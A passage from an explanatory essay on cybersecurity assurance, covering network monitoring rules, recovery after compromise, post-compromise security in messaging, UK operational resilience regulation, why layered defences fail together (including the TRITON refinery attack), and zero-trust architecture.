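FERC approved the standard but considered it too narrow, because it left out systems outside the network that control or monitor access to it. Industry associations objected that the extra monitoring would strain budgets and staff, and that more tools would produce more false positives and "alert fatigue". They also argued that systems that only monitor access carry less risk than those that grant it. FERC disagreed, reasoning that an attacker who takes over a monitoring system can learn from it how to get into the protected network.

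FERC replied to the concern about false alarms that companies could set their own alert thresholds and learn what normal traffic looks like, so that alarms go off only for signs of malicious intent. This is sensible advice, but the associations' concern was reasonable, because a higher threshold usually misses more intrusions. FERC gives no figures to show that a company can get the rates of false alarms and missed intrusions both low enough.

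NERC's board adopted the wider version, CIP-015-2, on 17 June 2026, according to *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026) by IESO, which operates Ontario's grid. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026) reports that FERC approved it on 10 August. Coyne's *Standards Update* (2026) says that the first version becomes enforceable on 1 October 2028 and that the second replaces it on 1 October 2029. Control centres must comply first, and Dragos dates the final phase to 1 October 2031, more than eight years after FERC's original instruction. Dragos also says that only 46 per cent of the industrial sites it assessed had adequate network monitoring. It sells such monitoring, and its clients may not be typical, but the figure suggests that many companies have a lot to install.

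According to *Internal Network Security Monitoring* (Georgoulis, 2026), the stated purpose of CIP-015-1 is to "improve the probability of detecting anomalous or unauthorized network activity". As FERC describes them, none of the standard's three requirements limits how long detection or response may take. A grid company could therefore install the sensors, keep and protect the data, and still take weeks to notice an intruder. By contrast, DPASA, an American military research project, set numerical targets for detection.

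## What can be recovered after a compromise, and what cannot?

Shutting an intruder out stops the damage from growing but does not undo it. The owner can repair some of the damage completely, some only by giving something up, and some not at all.

A loss is *restorable* if the owner can have the same thing back. The web shop can reinstall its web server, and it can reload its orders if a clean copy exists. A loss is *replaceable* if the owner can get a new thing that does the same job, such as a new key, a new router or new passwords for every account. An *irreversible* loss has no remedy. Nobody can undo an injury, or make a thief forget a secret or a copied design.

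Replacing keys after a compromise can take a lot of work. *Quantum-Resistant Networks* (2026) notes that if an attacker steals the master key of a server that hands out keys to a whole network, the operator has to reissue every key that depends on it, often by enrolling the users again. If each device took a technician ten minutes, a network of 50,000 devices would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for five people.

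A single theft can cause both recoverable and unrecoverable losses. If an attacker steals a mailbox password and reads the emails, changing the password makes the stolen one useless but doesn't undo the loss of privacy. Delay can also turn a recoverable loss into an unrecoverable one. A hospital can restore its prescription system, but if that takes two days, a patient may be harmed in the meantime.

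Roughly, then, the loss after a break-in is

*loss = cT + K + I*

where c is the cost of an hour without the service, T is the number of hours until it works again, K is the cost of replacements and I is the irreversible part. If an outage costs the shop £500 an hour and new keys and machines cost £8,000, a rebuild within 24 hours limits the first two terms to £20,000. It does nothing to limit I, since a rebuild can't undo a leak. A recovery claim can therefore support a damage bound only for restorable and replaceable losses. For irreversible ones, the owner has to rely on containment, fast detection or prevention.

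### How a messaging app regains its secrecy

The recovery claim with the best mathematical support concerns encrypted messages. In *On Post-compromise Security* (2016), Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and Garratt showed that some protocols can become secure again after an attacker has copied every key on the recipient's phone. They called this property *post-compromise security*. Cryptographers had generally believed that such recovery was impossible, since the attacker can do every calculation that the recipient can.

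*Realistic, Strong and Provable Key Exchange Security* (Garratt, 2018) proves that the old belief is correct if the phones carry only their long-term keys from one session to the next, because an attacker who has Bob's long-term key can then impersonate him. The solution is for the phones to also carry over a shared secret and keep changing it.

The change comes from a *Diffie–Hellman exchange*, which lets two people agree on a secret number while others listen. Suppose Alice and Bob publicly agree to take powers of 5 and keep the remainder after dividing by 23. Alice privately picks 6 and sends the remainder of 5⁶, which is 8. Bob privately picks 7 and sends the remainder of 5⁷, which is 17. Alice then raises 17 to the power of 6, Bob raises 8 to the power of 7, and both get a remainder of 12. A listener sees only the 8 and the 17 that they send. The listener could try every power with numbers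 this small, but nobody knows a practical way to work out Alice's and Bob's picks with the enormous numbers used in practice.

Each phone mixes the 12 into the secret it already shares with the other phone, then erases the old secret. An attacker who copied Bob's phone on Monday knows Monday's secret but not the 12 from Tuesday's exchange, so can't calculate the new secret.

This works only if the attacker doesn't alter Tuesday's exchange. An attacker who intercepts it can pick 10, send the remainder of 5¹⁰, which is 9, to both phones, and use the stolen secrets to make it look genuine. The attacker then shares the number 3 with Alice and 4 with Bob, and can read each message before passing it on. But Alice and Bob no longer share a secret, so any message that got past the attacker would be unreadable. As Garratt points out, an attacker who wants to avoid detection has to keep intercepting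 and relaying their messages indefinitely. An attacker who only listens to Tuesday's exchange gains nothing, provided that the attacker is no longer on Bob's phone and can't read the 7 there.

*Bridging Theory and Practice* (2026) states that if an attacker knows the key to a message Alice sent after the session healed, the attacker must have compromised the session again since then. Garratt's probabilistic version of this promise is that the attacker can't tell the new key from a random one noticeably better than by guessing, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

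Post-compromise security doesn't protect messages that the attacker has already read. *How fast do you heal?*, by Blazy, Boureanu and colleagues, describes it as limiting a breach to a certain number of messages. That number depends on how people use the app. Signal and WhatsApp refresh their secrets as a conversation goes back and forth, so if Bob sends thirty messages before Alice answers, an attacker with his keys may be able to read all thirty.

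Changing the secret can also cut off communication. Garratt proves that if each phone sends only one message per exchange, an attacker who temporarily controls the network can leave the two phones permanently unable to communicate, because one may have moved on to a new secret that the other never received. He fixes this by adding a third message and having Bob's phone store the possible new secrets until it knows which one Alice is using.

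A harder problem is that people lose phones and restore old backups. Cremers, Medinger and Naska (2024), in *Impossibility Results for Post-Compromise Security in Real-World Communication Systems*, point out that an app has to let these users start again, and that all they still share with their friends is a long-term identity. But an attacker who has copied the identity key can do the same. Signal allows up to 40 sessions between two people, so an attacker with Bob's identity key can open a new one with Alice even after all the others have healed. Alice sees a single stream of messages and can't tell that some come from the attacker.

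Cremers and colleagues prove that no app can avoid this if it lets users continue after every such loss. The conversation isn't guaranteed to heal once an attacker has taken both the identity key and the current secrets. If the attacker has only the current secrets, the conversation can heal if each new session retires the old ones. This is a good reason to keep the identity key in a chip that never releases it.

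Organisations face the same conflict at the help desk, because any procedure that lets in an employee who has lost every password and device will also let in an attacker who can complete it.

### What an organisation has to show

For an organisation, no theorem says that recovery will work. The owner has to show it with evidence about backups, dates, accounts and time.

The clean copy has to be somewhere the attacker can't reach. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reports in *Operational resilience* (2026) that financial firms have invested in data vaulting and immutable backups, which are copies that nobody can change or delete for a fixed period. A supplier's brochure is weak evidence that a copy is immutable. Stronger evidence would be a record that a tester with full administrator rights on the ordinary network tried and failed to destroy it. Copies also have to be kept long enough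 for one to predate the break-in. In Mandiant's espionage cases, the intruder had been inside for a median of 122 days. If the storage keeps each copy for only 30 days, every copy available after an intrusion of that length dates from after the break-in.

The owner also needs to know when the break-in began. Suppose the web shop discovers an intruder who entered 21 days ago. Last night's backup may contain the intruder's program or a hidden account, and the last copy that is certainly clean is three weeks old. Restoring it would lose three weeks of orders, although the owner promised to lose no more than a day's. The owner could instead reinstall the programs from their makers and carry over only the recent orders, after checking them against the payment company's records. If the logs don't go back far enough to date the break-in, as at the federal agency that CISA's testers attacked, the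 owner can't tell which copies are safe.

Rebuilding the *identity system*, which stores the accounts and decides who may log in, is harder than rebuilding a web server because every other machine relies on it. An attacker who controls it can create credentials that still work after the attacker has gone. Garratt studies a small version of this problem, in which an attacker can temporarily use a signing chip but can't extract its key. The attacker can have the chip sign false messages to use later. Garratt prevents this by requiring every signature to cover a fresh random number from the current session. An organisation rebuilding its identity system has to cancel every credential issued while the attacker controlled it, and show that staff can start the rebuild when nobody can log in.

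The order of these steps matters for the same reason as in messaging. If employees choose new passwords while the attacker is still watching, the attacker gets those too. The organisation first needs a period when the attacker cannot interfere, which often means disconnecting systems that people need.

Only a full restoration shows how long all this takes. Copying 400 terabytes from a backup over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 89 hours, even if nothing goes wrong. Restoring one server within two hours in a drill gives very little indication of how long a full restoration would take. Members of an FCA discussion group recommended using severe but plausible scenarios to test recovery at scale, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA cyber coordination group insights 2025*.

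### Seven weeks without online clothes

Such an interval was expensive for the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S) in April 2025, when it had to halt all orders through its website and apps, as Maguire (2026) reports in *Cyber attack hit M&S profits by £131.3m*. Online clothing orders stopped for seven weeks, according to Retail Gazette's *Marks & Spencer expects return to profit growth after cyber attack* (2026).

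Marks & Spencer's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) links a 7.7 per cent fall in fashion, home and beauty sales to the pause in online trading and in access to its systems, which disrupted the flow of stock. Such pauses can stop an attacker from spreading, but they also cause losses, so a bound on the damage has to include the cost of the response.

M&S's adjusted profit before tax fell by about £210 million, from £881.1 million to £671.4 million. The later figure includes £100 million of insurance money and leaves out £131.3 million of costs linked to the incident. Without the insurance money and with those costs included, the fall would have been about £441 million. This is only a rough guide to the damage, since profits would have changed somewhat even without an attack. In 2025, interactive investor's *M&S follows hack with strongest finances in years*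 put the expected hit to operating profit at £300 million.

The losses also continued after the website came back. In the second half of the financial year, sales of fashion, home and beauty products grew by only 0.2 per cent, because some items were still scarce and the company was clearing seasonal stock that it could no longer sell at full price. Over the whole year, the division's adjusted operating profit fell by 55.4 per cent. Multiplying the hourly cost of an outage by its length in hours will therefore underestimate the loss, unless the hourly cost includes these later effects.

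The food retailer Co-op and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover also suffered attacks in 2025. Both companies said they shut down some systems themselves to contain the damage. Jaguar Land Rover's most visible loss was weeks of car production, but it could restart production afterwards. The Co-op also had its members' personal details stolen, and restoring a backup cannot make those private again.

### Recovery arguments that regulators require

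The FCA lists all three attacks as severe but plausible scenarios that financial firms should consider in their testing. Firms must make a recovery argument under its rules and those of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.

A firm first identifies its *important business services*, such as making payments for customers. For each one it sets an *impact tolerance*, the maximum tolerable disruption, measured in time and any other relevant unit. The FCA defines this as the point at which further disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or put the financial system at risk. The firm then maps the people, technology and suppliers that the service needs, tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in a severe but plausible disruption, and explains the results in a self-assessment. The PRA requires the firm's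 management body to approve the tolerances and the self-assessment. Regulators also expect a firm to tell them if it exceeds a tolerance, according to JD Supra's *New operational resilience requirements and guidance for UK financial services firms*.

This is close to the conditional claim, with the impact tolerance as the damage bound and the scenarios as the tolerated compromises. The rules also base the bound on harm to customers and markets, so a firm can't set a five-day tolerance just because it needs five days to recover.

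The word "plausible" is a weak point because it replaces a claim about which scenarios are covered, and the firm itself first decides what counts as plausible. A bank that couldn't recover from losing its data centre and its backups together might decide that such a loss is implausible. The PRA's *Operational Resilience* is stricter for market infrastructures, such as payment systems, which must prepare for "extreme" but plausible scenarios. The FCA also warns that scenarios once considered implausible may now be more likely.

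Time alone is also a poor measure of some harms. A two-day limit on payment outages allows the same delay on a quiet day as on the day most people receive their wages. The most mature firms have therefore considered value and volume as well as duration, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and PRA joint publication* (2025).

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, prescribes more of the method than the British rules do. Financial firms must set two objectives for each function: how quickly it has to be working again and how much recent data it can lose. If they restore backups on their own systems, they must use systems that are physically and logically separate from the ones that failed. The British rules focus more directly on how much disruption customers and markets can bear. A firm could use DORA's two objectives as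 part of its evidence under the British rules, but it would still have to show that meeting them prevents intolerable harm.

British firms had until 31 March 2025 to complete their mapping and testing. A year later, the FCA reported good progress but recognised that many firms would find it hard to stay within their tolerances in some scenarios, particularly a severe cyber attack or a major outage at a supplier. Covington's *UK operational resilience rules FCA's findings one year on* (2026) describes firms that told the regulator they could recover from any scenario, without evidence of enough testing. The FCA asked how their boards could have been assured enough to approve that claim. Other firms had mapped their technology but not all their suppliers, or had written communications plans but never tested them.

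In a 2024 stress test run by regulators, firms modelled how suspected, confirmed and prolonged attacks would affect the settlement of transactions, according to A&O Shearman's *PRA thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025). One finding was that customers may be unable to move wholesale payments, the large payments between financial institutions and big companies, to another provider, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025). If so, the length of the disruption depends on how quickly the attacked firm can recover.

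The Bank of England's CBEST programme has testers imitate real attackers on the live systems of important financial institutions. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* (2025) reports that the 2025 review found overly permissive access controls, poor configuration and weak encryption of stored data. These faults can let an intruder reach more systems, leaving the firm with more to rebuild. But the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) describes the programme as assessing protection, detection and response, so a bank could do well in a CBEST test without ever having restored its systems from a backup.

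## What do extra layers of defence add when one attacker faces them all?

Few organisations rely on a single safeguard. Even the web shop has a limit in its database, an alarm and a technician. The usual argument for *layered defence* is that an attacker has to get past every layer, so the chance of getting past them all is found by multiplying the chances for each layer. If each of three layers stops 99 attacks in 100, only one attack in a million should get past all three (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001).

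This is right only if the layers fail independently, but an attacker who gets past one layer is usually much more likely to get past the next. Somebody who has just got past a good firewall is probably not an ordinary attacker, so an owner who learns of it should have less confidence in the remaining layers.

### Why the chances don't multiply

The mathematics comes from software engineering. In the 1980s, engineers had separate teams write the same program, hoping the teams would make different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee showed why separate teams aren't enough in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). Their argument starts from the fact that some inputs are harder to handle than others, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini explain in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001).

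Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. If the teams really work separately, two programs fail on that particular input with a chance of θ(x) × θ(x). But nobody knows which input will come next, so the chance that both fail is the average of θ² over all the inputs:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs from one input to another. If failures were independent, the probability that both programs fail would be the squared average. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so two programs will fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their programmers have never met. In a small invented example by Littlewood and colleagues, one program fails on 0.58 per cent of inputs and two fail together on 0.37 per cent, whereas independence would predict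 0.003 per cent.

The same formula applies to two layers of defence if x is an attack and θ(x) is the chance that it gets past a layer. Suppose that 90 per cent of attackers are ordinary and have a 0.01 chance of getting past any given layer, while the other 10 per cent are skilled and have a 0.5 chance. The average chance is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.059. The chance of getting past two layers is the square of that average, about 0.0035, plus the variance, about 0.0216, which gives 0.0251. The chance of getting past three layers is the average of the cubes, 0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.5³, or about 0.0125.

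| Layers | Predicted by independence | True chance of getting through | True chance ÷ prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.35% | 2.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 0.02% | 1.25% | 61 |
| 4 | 0.001% | 0.63% | 516 |

The prediction becomes less accurate with every layer because each layer leaves a higher proportion of skilled attackers to face the next. Skilled attackers are 10 per cent of those who reach the first layer, 85 per cent of those who reach the second and more than 99 per cent of those who reach the third. From then on, each new layer only halves the number who get through. The owner would need nine layers to get the protection that multiplication predicts for three.

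Some security engineers object to this kind of calculation because attackers act on purpose, not at random. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that the owner still doesn't know who will attack, when or how, and that probability is the right way to describe that uncertainty. They admit that past data are close to useless for predicting a one-off attack by a hostile government. I therefore put little weight on any particular figure for the share of skilled attackers. The comparison is more robust, because multiplying the averages gives too low an answer for layers like these unless every attacker is equally likely to get through.

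### Attackers who try again

Each attacker in the table makes one attempt. A skilled attacker in this example has a 0.125 chance of getting past all three layers. The chance of failing 20 independent attempts is 0.875 to the power of 20, or about 7 per cent, so a skilled attacker who tries 20 times gets through about 93 per cent of the time. An ordinary attacker who tries 20 times has a chance of only about one in 50,000. If every attacker tries 20 times, the share who get through is close to the share who are skilled.

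Real attempts are seldom independent. An attacker with one tool that doesn't work gains nothing by running it 20 times, but an attacker who learns from each failure does better than calculated.

In the calculation, the attacker also has to start again after every failure. If there are three layers and each lets the attacker through half the time, getting through all three takes an average of 14 tries at individual layers. An attacker who can stay past each layer while working on the next needs an average of only six. An owner who wants to use the larger figure has to show that the defenders will notice each failure and throw the attacker out.

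An error message that reveals which layer stopped an attacker can make the work of breaking the layers add up instead of multiply. Suppose a login asks for two secret four-digit codes. There are 100 million combinations, and an attacker who sees only "login failed" may have to try them all. If the message reveals which code was wrong, the attacker can find one and then the other in at most 20,000 tries.

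### Choosing layers with different weaknesses

The result for separately written programs assumes that the same inputs are hard for all of them. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, published by Littlewood and Miller in 1989, drops that assumption. If the makers of A and B use different methods, each has its own difficulty function, and

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

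The covariance is positive if the inputs that defeat A also tend to defeat B. If the inputs that are hard for A are easy for B, the covariance is negative, and the pair fails less often than it would if A and B failed independently.

Two intrusion detectors with opposite weaknesses can miss fewer attacks together than independence would predict. In a hypothetical example, half of all attacks use a malicious program and half use a stolen password. Detector A misses 1 per cent of the malicious programs and 21 per cent of the stolen passwords, and detector B does the reverse. Each misses 11 per cent of attacks on average, so if their misses were independent across all attacks, both would miss 1.21 per cent. If their misses are instead independent within each type of attack, both miss 0.01 × 0.21, or 0.21 per cent, about a sixth as many.

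The advantage may disappear if the attacker can change methods between layers. Suppose A and B are barriers, one behind the other, with the same weaknesses as the detectors. An attacker who uses a stolen password on A and a malicious program on B has a 0.21 × 0.21, or 4.4 per cent, chance of getting past both. That is 21 times the figure for the detectors, which both watch the same action. Before claiming the benefit of different weaknesses, the owner has to check that an attacker must use the same method against both layers.

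Littlewood and colleagues saw no way at the time to justify assuming negative covariance for a real system, since engineers rarely know the weaknesses of their methods well enough. Littlewood and Strigini are a little more hopeful about detectors, because a designer can see which clues each one uses and work out which attacks it is likely to miss.

They also give a more modest rule that does not depend on independence. For each type of attack, two detectors together miss no more than the better one misses alone. In the example, the better detector for each type misses 1 per cent of the malicious programs or stolen passwords, so the pair misses at most 1 per cent of all attacks, compared with 11 per cent for either detector alone. This limit holds even if the mix of attacks changes, which matters because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, attackers control the mix.

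I think an assurance case should normally use this figure. Calculating it requires test results for each type of attack, but Littlewood and Strigini complain that testers often published only averages. The figure also shows when a second layer should get no credit. For the ordinary and skilled attackers in the table, every layer has the same weakness, so the rule gives 5.9 per cent however many layers the owner adds.

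### Twenty-seven programs and one specification

The best-known experiment on independence, from 1986, is reported in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working from the same specification, 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to examine simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set could have removed the same faults from all of them.

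Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed in less than 1 per cent of cases.

If the programs failed independently at those rates, we would expect about 126 cases in which more than one failed. There were 1,255, about ten times as many, and in two of them eight programs failed at once. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 cases, and one of the Irvine programs, which failed on fewer than one case in 1,000 overall, failed on all 323 of them.

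The students could make the same mistakes without copying from each other. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when the computer rounds. More than one student forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs.

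They cautioned that they had tested only one small problem and that most of the programmers had little professional experience. They also didn't conclude that using several versions is useless. Littlewood and colleagues report that taking the majority output of three of the 27 programs is on average about ten times as reliable as using a single program. But some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs, so an owner can't infer a particular group's reliability from the average.

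That tenfold improvement was also measured on random inputs, whereas an attacker would choose theirs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people working separately make the same mistakes, but poor evidence of how much a vote would help against someone looking for those mistakes.

Cost used to limit N-version programming, since three versions cost roughly three times as much to write as one. *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that language models have made programs so cheap to produce that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. If one model writes all the versions, though, there is reason to expect them to share mistakes, and the owner would have to test for this.

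### Different operating systems

Replicated systems such as Spire depend on the replicas having different flaws. *Diverse Intrusion-tolerant Systems*, by Henriques, Bessani and Neves, states that the usual assumption that replicas fail independently holds against an attacker only if they don't contain similar vulnerabilities.

One way to meet this condition is to run each replica on a different operating system. *OS diversity for intrusion tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2011) tested this idea using the US government's National Vulnerability Database. It counted the vulnerabilities reported over roughly 15 years that affected more than one of 11 operating systems, and found few in common for several combinations. A later version of the study covering 18 years reached much the same conclusion, that a careful choice of operating systems can avoid most shared vulnerabilities. The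 choice matters because systems that share a lot of code tend to share its flaws.

The choice of application matters as well as the choice of operating system. Other researchers examined more than 6,000 vulnerabilities published in 2007. Over 98.5 per cent of the vulnerable applications had a substitute that could do the same job, and most of the substitutes either lacked the flaw or resisted the same attack code. But when the same application ran on a different operating system, it was more than 80 per cent likely to have the same flaw. The attacker would usually have needed different code, so changing the operating system would have added some work without removing the flaw. SRI's web server ran Apache on two of its four platforms, so those two probably shared most of Apache's flaws.

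These counts include only flaws that somebody found and reported. A database also can't show whether an attacker has separate attacks for two systems with no flaw in common. Using different operating systems is a good defence against a worm that carries one attack, such as Code Red, but a weaker one against a well-funded team that can buy or develop an attack for each system, because the team's skill is then the common cause of the failures.

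### When one theft opens every layer

The dependence in the table comes from differences between attackers. A *common-cause compromise* can be much more direct, as when one administrator's password opens every layer. Suppose that three layers really are independent and that each lets through one attack in 100. If there is also a chance of one in 1,000 that the attacker has the administrator's password, then

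P(all three fail) = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.001

This is about 1,000 times the figure without the password. A fourth layer that accepts the same password would make almost no difference, because the result can never fall below 0.001. The owner would do much better to spend the money protecting the password or giving each layer a different one.

Whether copies of a defence help depends on what the attacker is trying to do. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the internet's 13 root servers, which help computers find the addresses of websites. A fire at one site is very unlikely to coincide with fires at the other 12. An attacker who has to guess a separate, well-chosen password for each server has about 13 times as much work. But if all 13 have the same hidden way in, the extra servers add almost no protection. And if breaking into any one server lets an attacker corrupt the whole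 set, 13 servers are worse than one because the attacker has more targets to choose from.

A claim that a system has "13 independent servers" is incomplete unless the assurance case specifies which threats it covers. Servers that would not all burn in the same fire may still share a software flaw.

### TRITON and the last automatic safeguard

Oil refineries and chemical plants have an especially strong tradition of layered protection. A computerised control system runs the process. A separate *safety instrumented system* monitors the process for dangerous conditions and shuts it down if the control system fails to keep it safe. Nozomi Networks' *TRITON* (2018) describes such systems as the last line of automated safety defence.

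When engineers are thinking about accidents, they have good reason to multiply the failure rates of the control system and the safety system, because a worn sensor in one doesn't wear out a sensor in the other. Suppose, for illustration, that the control system lets the process become dangerous once in ten years, and the safety system fails on one such occasion in 1,000. An accident should then happen about once in 10,000 years.

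In 2017, an attacker got into both the control system and the safety controllers at one plant. Tripwire's *New Triton Attack Framework Targeting ICS Systems*, which summarises findings by the security firm FireEye, says that the attacker could already have shut down the plant from the control system. Instead, the attacker went on to the safety controllers, which FireEye believed was meant to cause the greatest possible damage. The attacker reached them through the workstation that engineers use to program them, and tried to reprogram them with malware known as TRITON or Trisis.

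The controllers had redundant processing units that checked one another's application code. *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, from Automation World, reports that the code failed this check in some controllers, which then went into a safe state and shut down the process. CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017) quotes FireEye as saying that the shutdown prompted the owner to investigate.

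In 2022, the US Department of Justice made public an indictment accusing Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute, and unnamed accomplices of hacking a foreign refinery between May and September 2017. The indictment doesn't name the refinery, but Hart Energy reports that the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia and that earlier reports identified it as Petro Rabigh, on the Red Sea. The attack triggered two emergency shutdowns, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. The refinery's work involved sulphur, as Fortune (2022) notes, and an accident could have caused an explosion or released toxic gas.

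The incident was only partly a success for layered defence. The plant shut down safely, nobody was reported hurt, and the check between redundant units worked, leading to the discovery of an intruder whom the other defences had missed. But Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019), in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping*, say that the attackers caused the shutdown inadvertently. The owner got a warning because of that mistake, and can't count on the next attacker to make the same one.

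The shutdown also isn't evidence that the two systems were independent. By then the attacker had reached both, so multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities no longer gave the chance of a dangerous failure. That chance depended on whether one team could write working code for the safety controllers, which a failure rate of one in 1,000 from years of accidental faults doesn't measure.

Part of the attack used an ordinary function of the safety controllers, which engineers need for loading new programs. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early analysis, reported that the malware used no inherent vulnerability in Schneider Electric's equipment. In January 2018, however, Schneider Electric disclosed that the malware had also exploited a previously unknown flaw in older versions of the controllers' built-in software to gain higher privileges. Buying the control and safety systems from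 different manufacturers would not have been enough to prevent the attack if the attacker could still reach both from the same network.

The advice that followed shows what independence would have required. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security told operators never to connect a laptop from another network to the safety network before cleaning it properly. The controllers have a physical key switch with a "program mode". Operators should see an alarm whenever the switch is in this mode, and staff should remove the key and keep it somewhere secure. Removing the key is a good barrier against a remote attacker, but only if engineers turn the switch out of program mode after every change.

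Miller and colleagues also reported that the same attacker had entered a second plant. According to CERT-EU (2019), the intruder was allegedly in that plant's network for almost a year before reaching the safety system's engineering workstation. The layers may have slowed the intruder down, but the delay helps only if defenders notice something in that time. The intruder could not have reached a mechanical relief valve, like the one on the imaginary boiler, at any point during the year.

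### What a layering claim should document

An owner who wants credit for several layers should record everything that one attacker could use against more than one of them.

The owner should check credentials first, because problems with them are easy to overlook and easy to fix. The owner should list every password, key and account that works on each layer, including those for backups, remote support and emergencies. Separate passwords may not be enough if the same identity provider, the service that confirms who is logging in, can reset them all. To test the separation, the owner can give a tester one layer's credentials and see which other layers those credentials open.

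The record of administrators should name people as well as accounts. Two layers with different passwords still share a weakness if one person knows both passwords, keeps them on one laptop or can be tricked into changing both layers' settings.

Product names don't reliably show whether two layers share suppliers or software. Security products from different companies may contain the same open-source library, run on the same operating system, or receive updates from servers at the same hosting company. To find these overlaps, the owner needs an inventory of what each product contains and how it receives updates. Similarly, several safeguards built on one AI model may miss the same attacks.

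Shared testing can also make layers more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off: debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the differences between versions. If one team tests all of a company's defences with the same methods, the company will fix the weaknesses those methods reveal, and those that remain may be common to every layer. Having a second team test with different methods is a sensible precaution.

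Finally, the owner should describe what an attacker learns from a failed attempt. Error messages, response times and a sudden disconnection can show which layer stopped the attack. The attacker can also learn this by buying a copy of the product and practising on it at home, where they can fail repeatedly without setting off alarms. For a widely sold product, it is safest to assume that the attacker has already made the first 19 of the 20 attempts somewhere else.

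Layers of defence don't have to be independent to be worth having. In the example, going from one layer to three reduces an ordinary attacker's chance of success from one in 100 to one in a million, and a skilled attacker's from a half to an eighth. Attackers who need more attempts also spend more time and money, and some will choose another target.

Each failed attempt also gives the defenders a chance to notice the attacker. Suppose they notice 20 per cent of failed attempts and then shut the attacker out for good. A skilled attacker who keeps trying until shut out would get through one layer about 83 per cent of the time, and three layers about 42 per cent of the time. Without detection, a persistent attacker would eventually get through in both cases.

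Layers that work differently can also improve detection. *Diversity Based Detection of Security Anomalies* describes a method that gives the same input to components that do the same job in different ways and compares their responses. In the best circumstances, it can detect an attack nobody has seen before, because the attack affects one component and not another.

This is a good reason to build the layers, but it supports a different claim from the one about multiplied probabilities. The owner is now claiming that the layers will delay a skilled attacker long enough, and make the attack noticeable enough, for somebody to respond. The 20 per cent figure therefore needs the same kind of evidence as any other claim about detection.

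## What does a zero-trust architecture prove?

A traditional office network has one strong barrier at its edge. Employees and machines inside the network can connect to most of the servers, and so can an intruder who gets past the barrier. Under *zero trust*, being inside the network no longer gives anyone this access, and the system checks each request for a server or a file separately.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a NIST guideline, defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for enforcing "least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network "viewed as compromised". *Least privilege* means that people and programs get only the access their tasks require. The idea is older than the name. A group called the Jericho Forum was already arguing in 2004 against relying on one barrier around a large network, and John Kindervag, an analyst at the research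 firm Forrester, coined the term in 2010. Google built an early large version, BeyondCorp, which lets its employees work from any network without first connecting to the office network.

A zero-trust architecture assumes that an attacker controls the network and usually some of the laptops, but not the services that authorize requests. If those services are uncompromised, the architecture can support the claim that an attacker who controls one laptop can reach only what that laptop's user is allowed to reach. Whether the loss stays within a damage bound depends on how much that user is allowed to reach.

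### One request for the payroll server

Maya works in the personnel department of an imaginary company with 600 employees, and wants to open the payroll server from her company laptop. In the arrangement that Rose and colleagues describe for company-owned laptops, her request goes through these steps:

1. A program on the laptop, the *agent*, sends the request to the *policy administrator*, which sets up and closes connections.
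2. The policy administrator passes it to the *policy engine*, which makes the decision. The engine uses Maya's identity record, a report on the laptop's condition (for example, whether its software is up to date), the rules for the payroll server, and any warnings of current attacks.
3. If the answer is yes, the policy administrator opens an encrypted connection between the agent and a *gateway* directly in front of the payroll server. The server communicates only with the gateway.
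4. The connection closes when Maya finishes, or earlier if the policy administrator orders it, perhaps because of an alarm.

The policy engine and policy administrator make up the *policy decision point*. The agent and the gateway enforce the decision. If Maya then wants the sales database, the process starts again, because approval for one server doesn't carry over to another.

Tom works in the warehouse, and an attacker has put malicious software on his laptop. On the old network, that software could have connected to the payroll server and tried one known flaw after another. Now the gateway has no approved connection between Tom and that server, so the attacker can't start trying them. This protection doesn't depend on anyone noticing the infection.

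The web shop would gain less from zero trust, because its web server has to answer anonymous visitors, whose computers the owner can't inspect. Rose and colleagues say that the principles of zero trust don't directly apply to a public page. The owner could still apply them to staff access and to the web server's requests to the database.

### Seven tenets as premises

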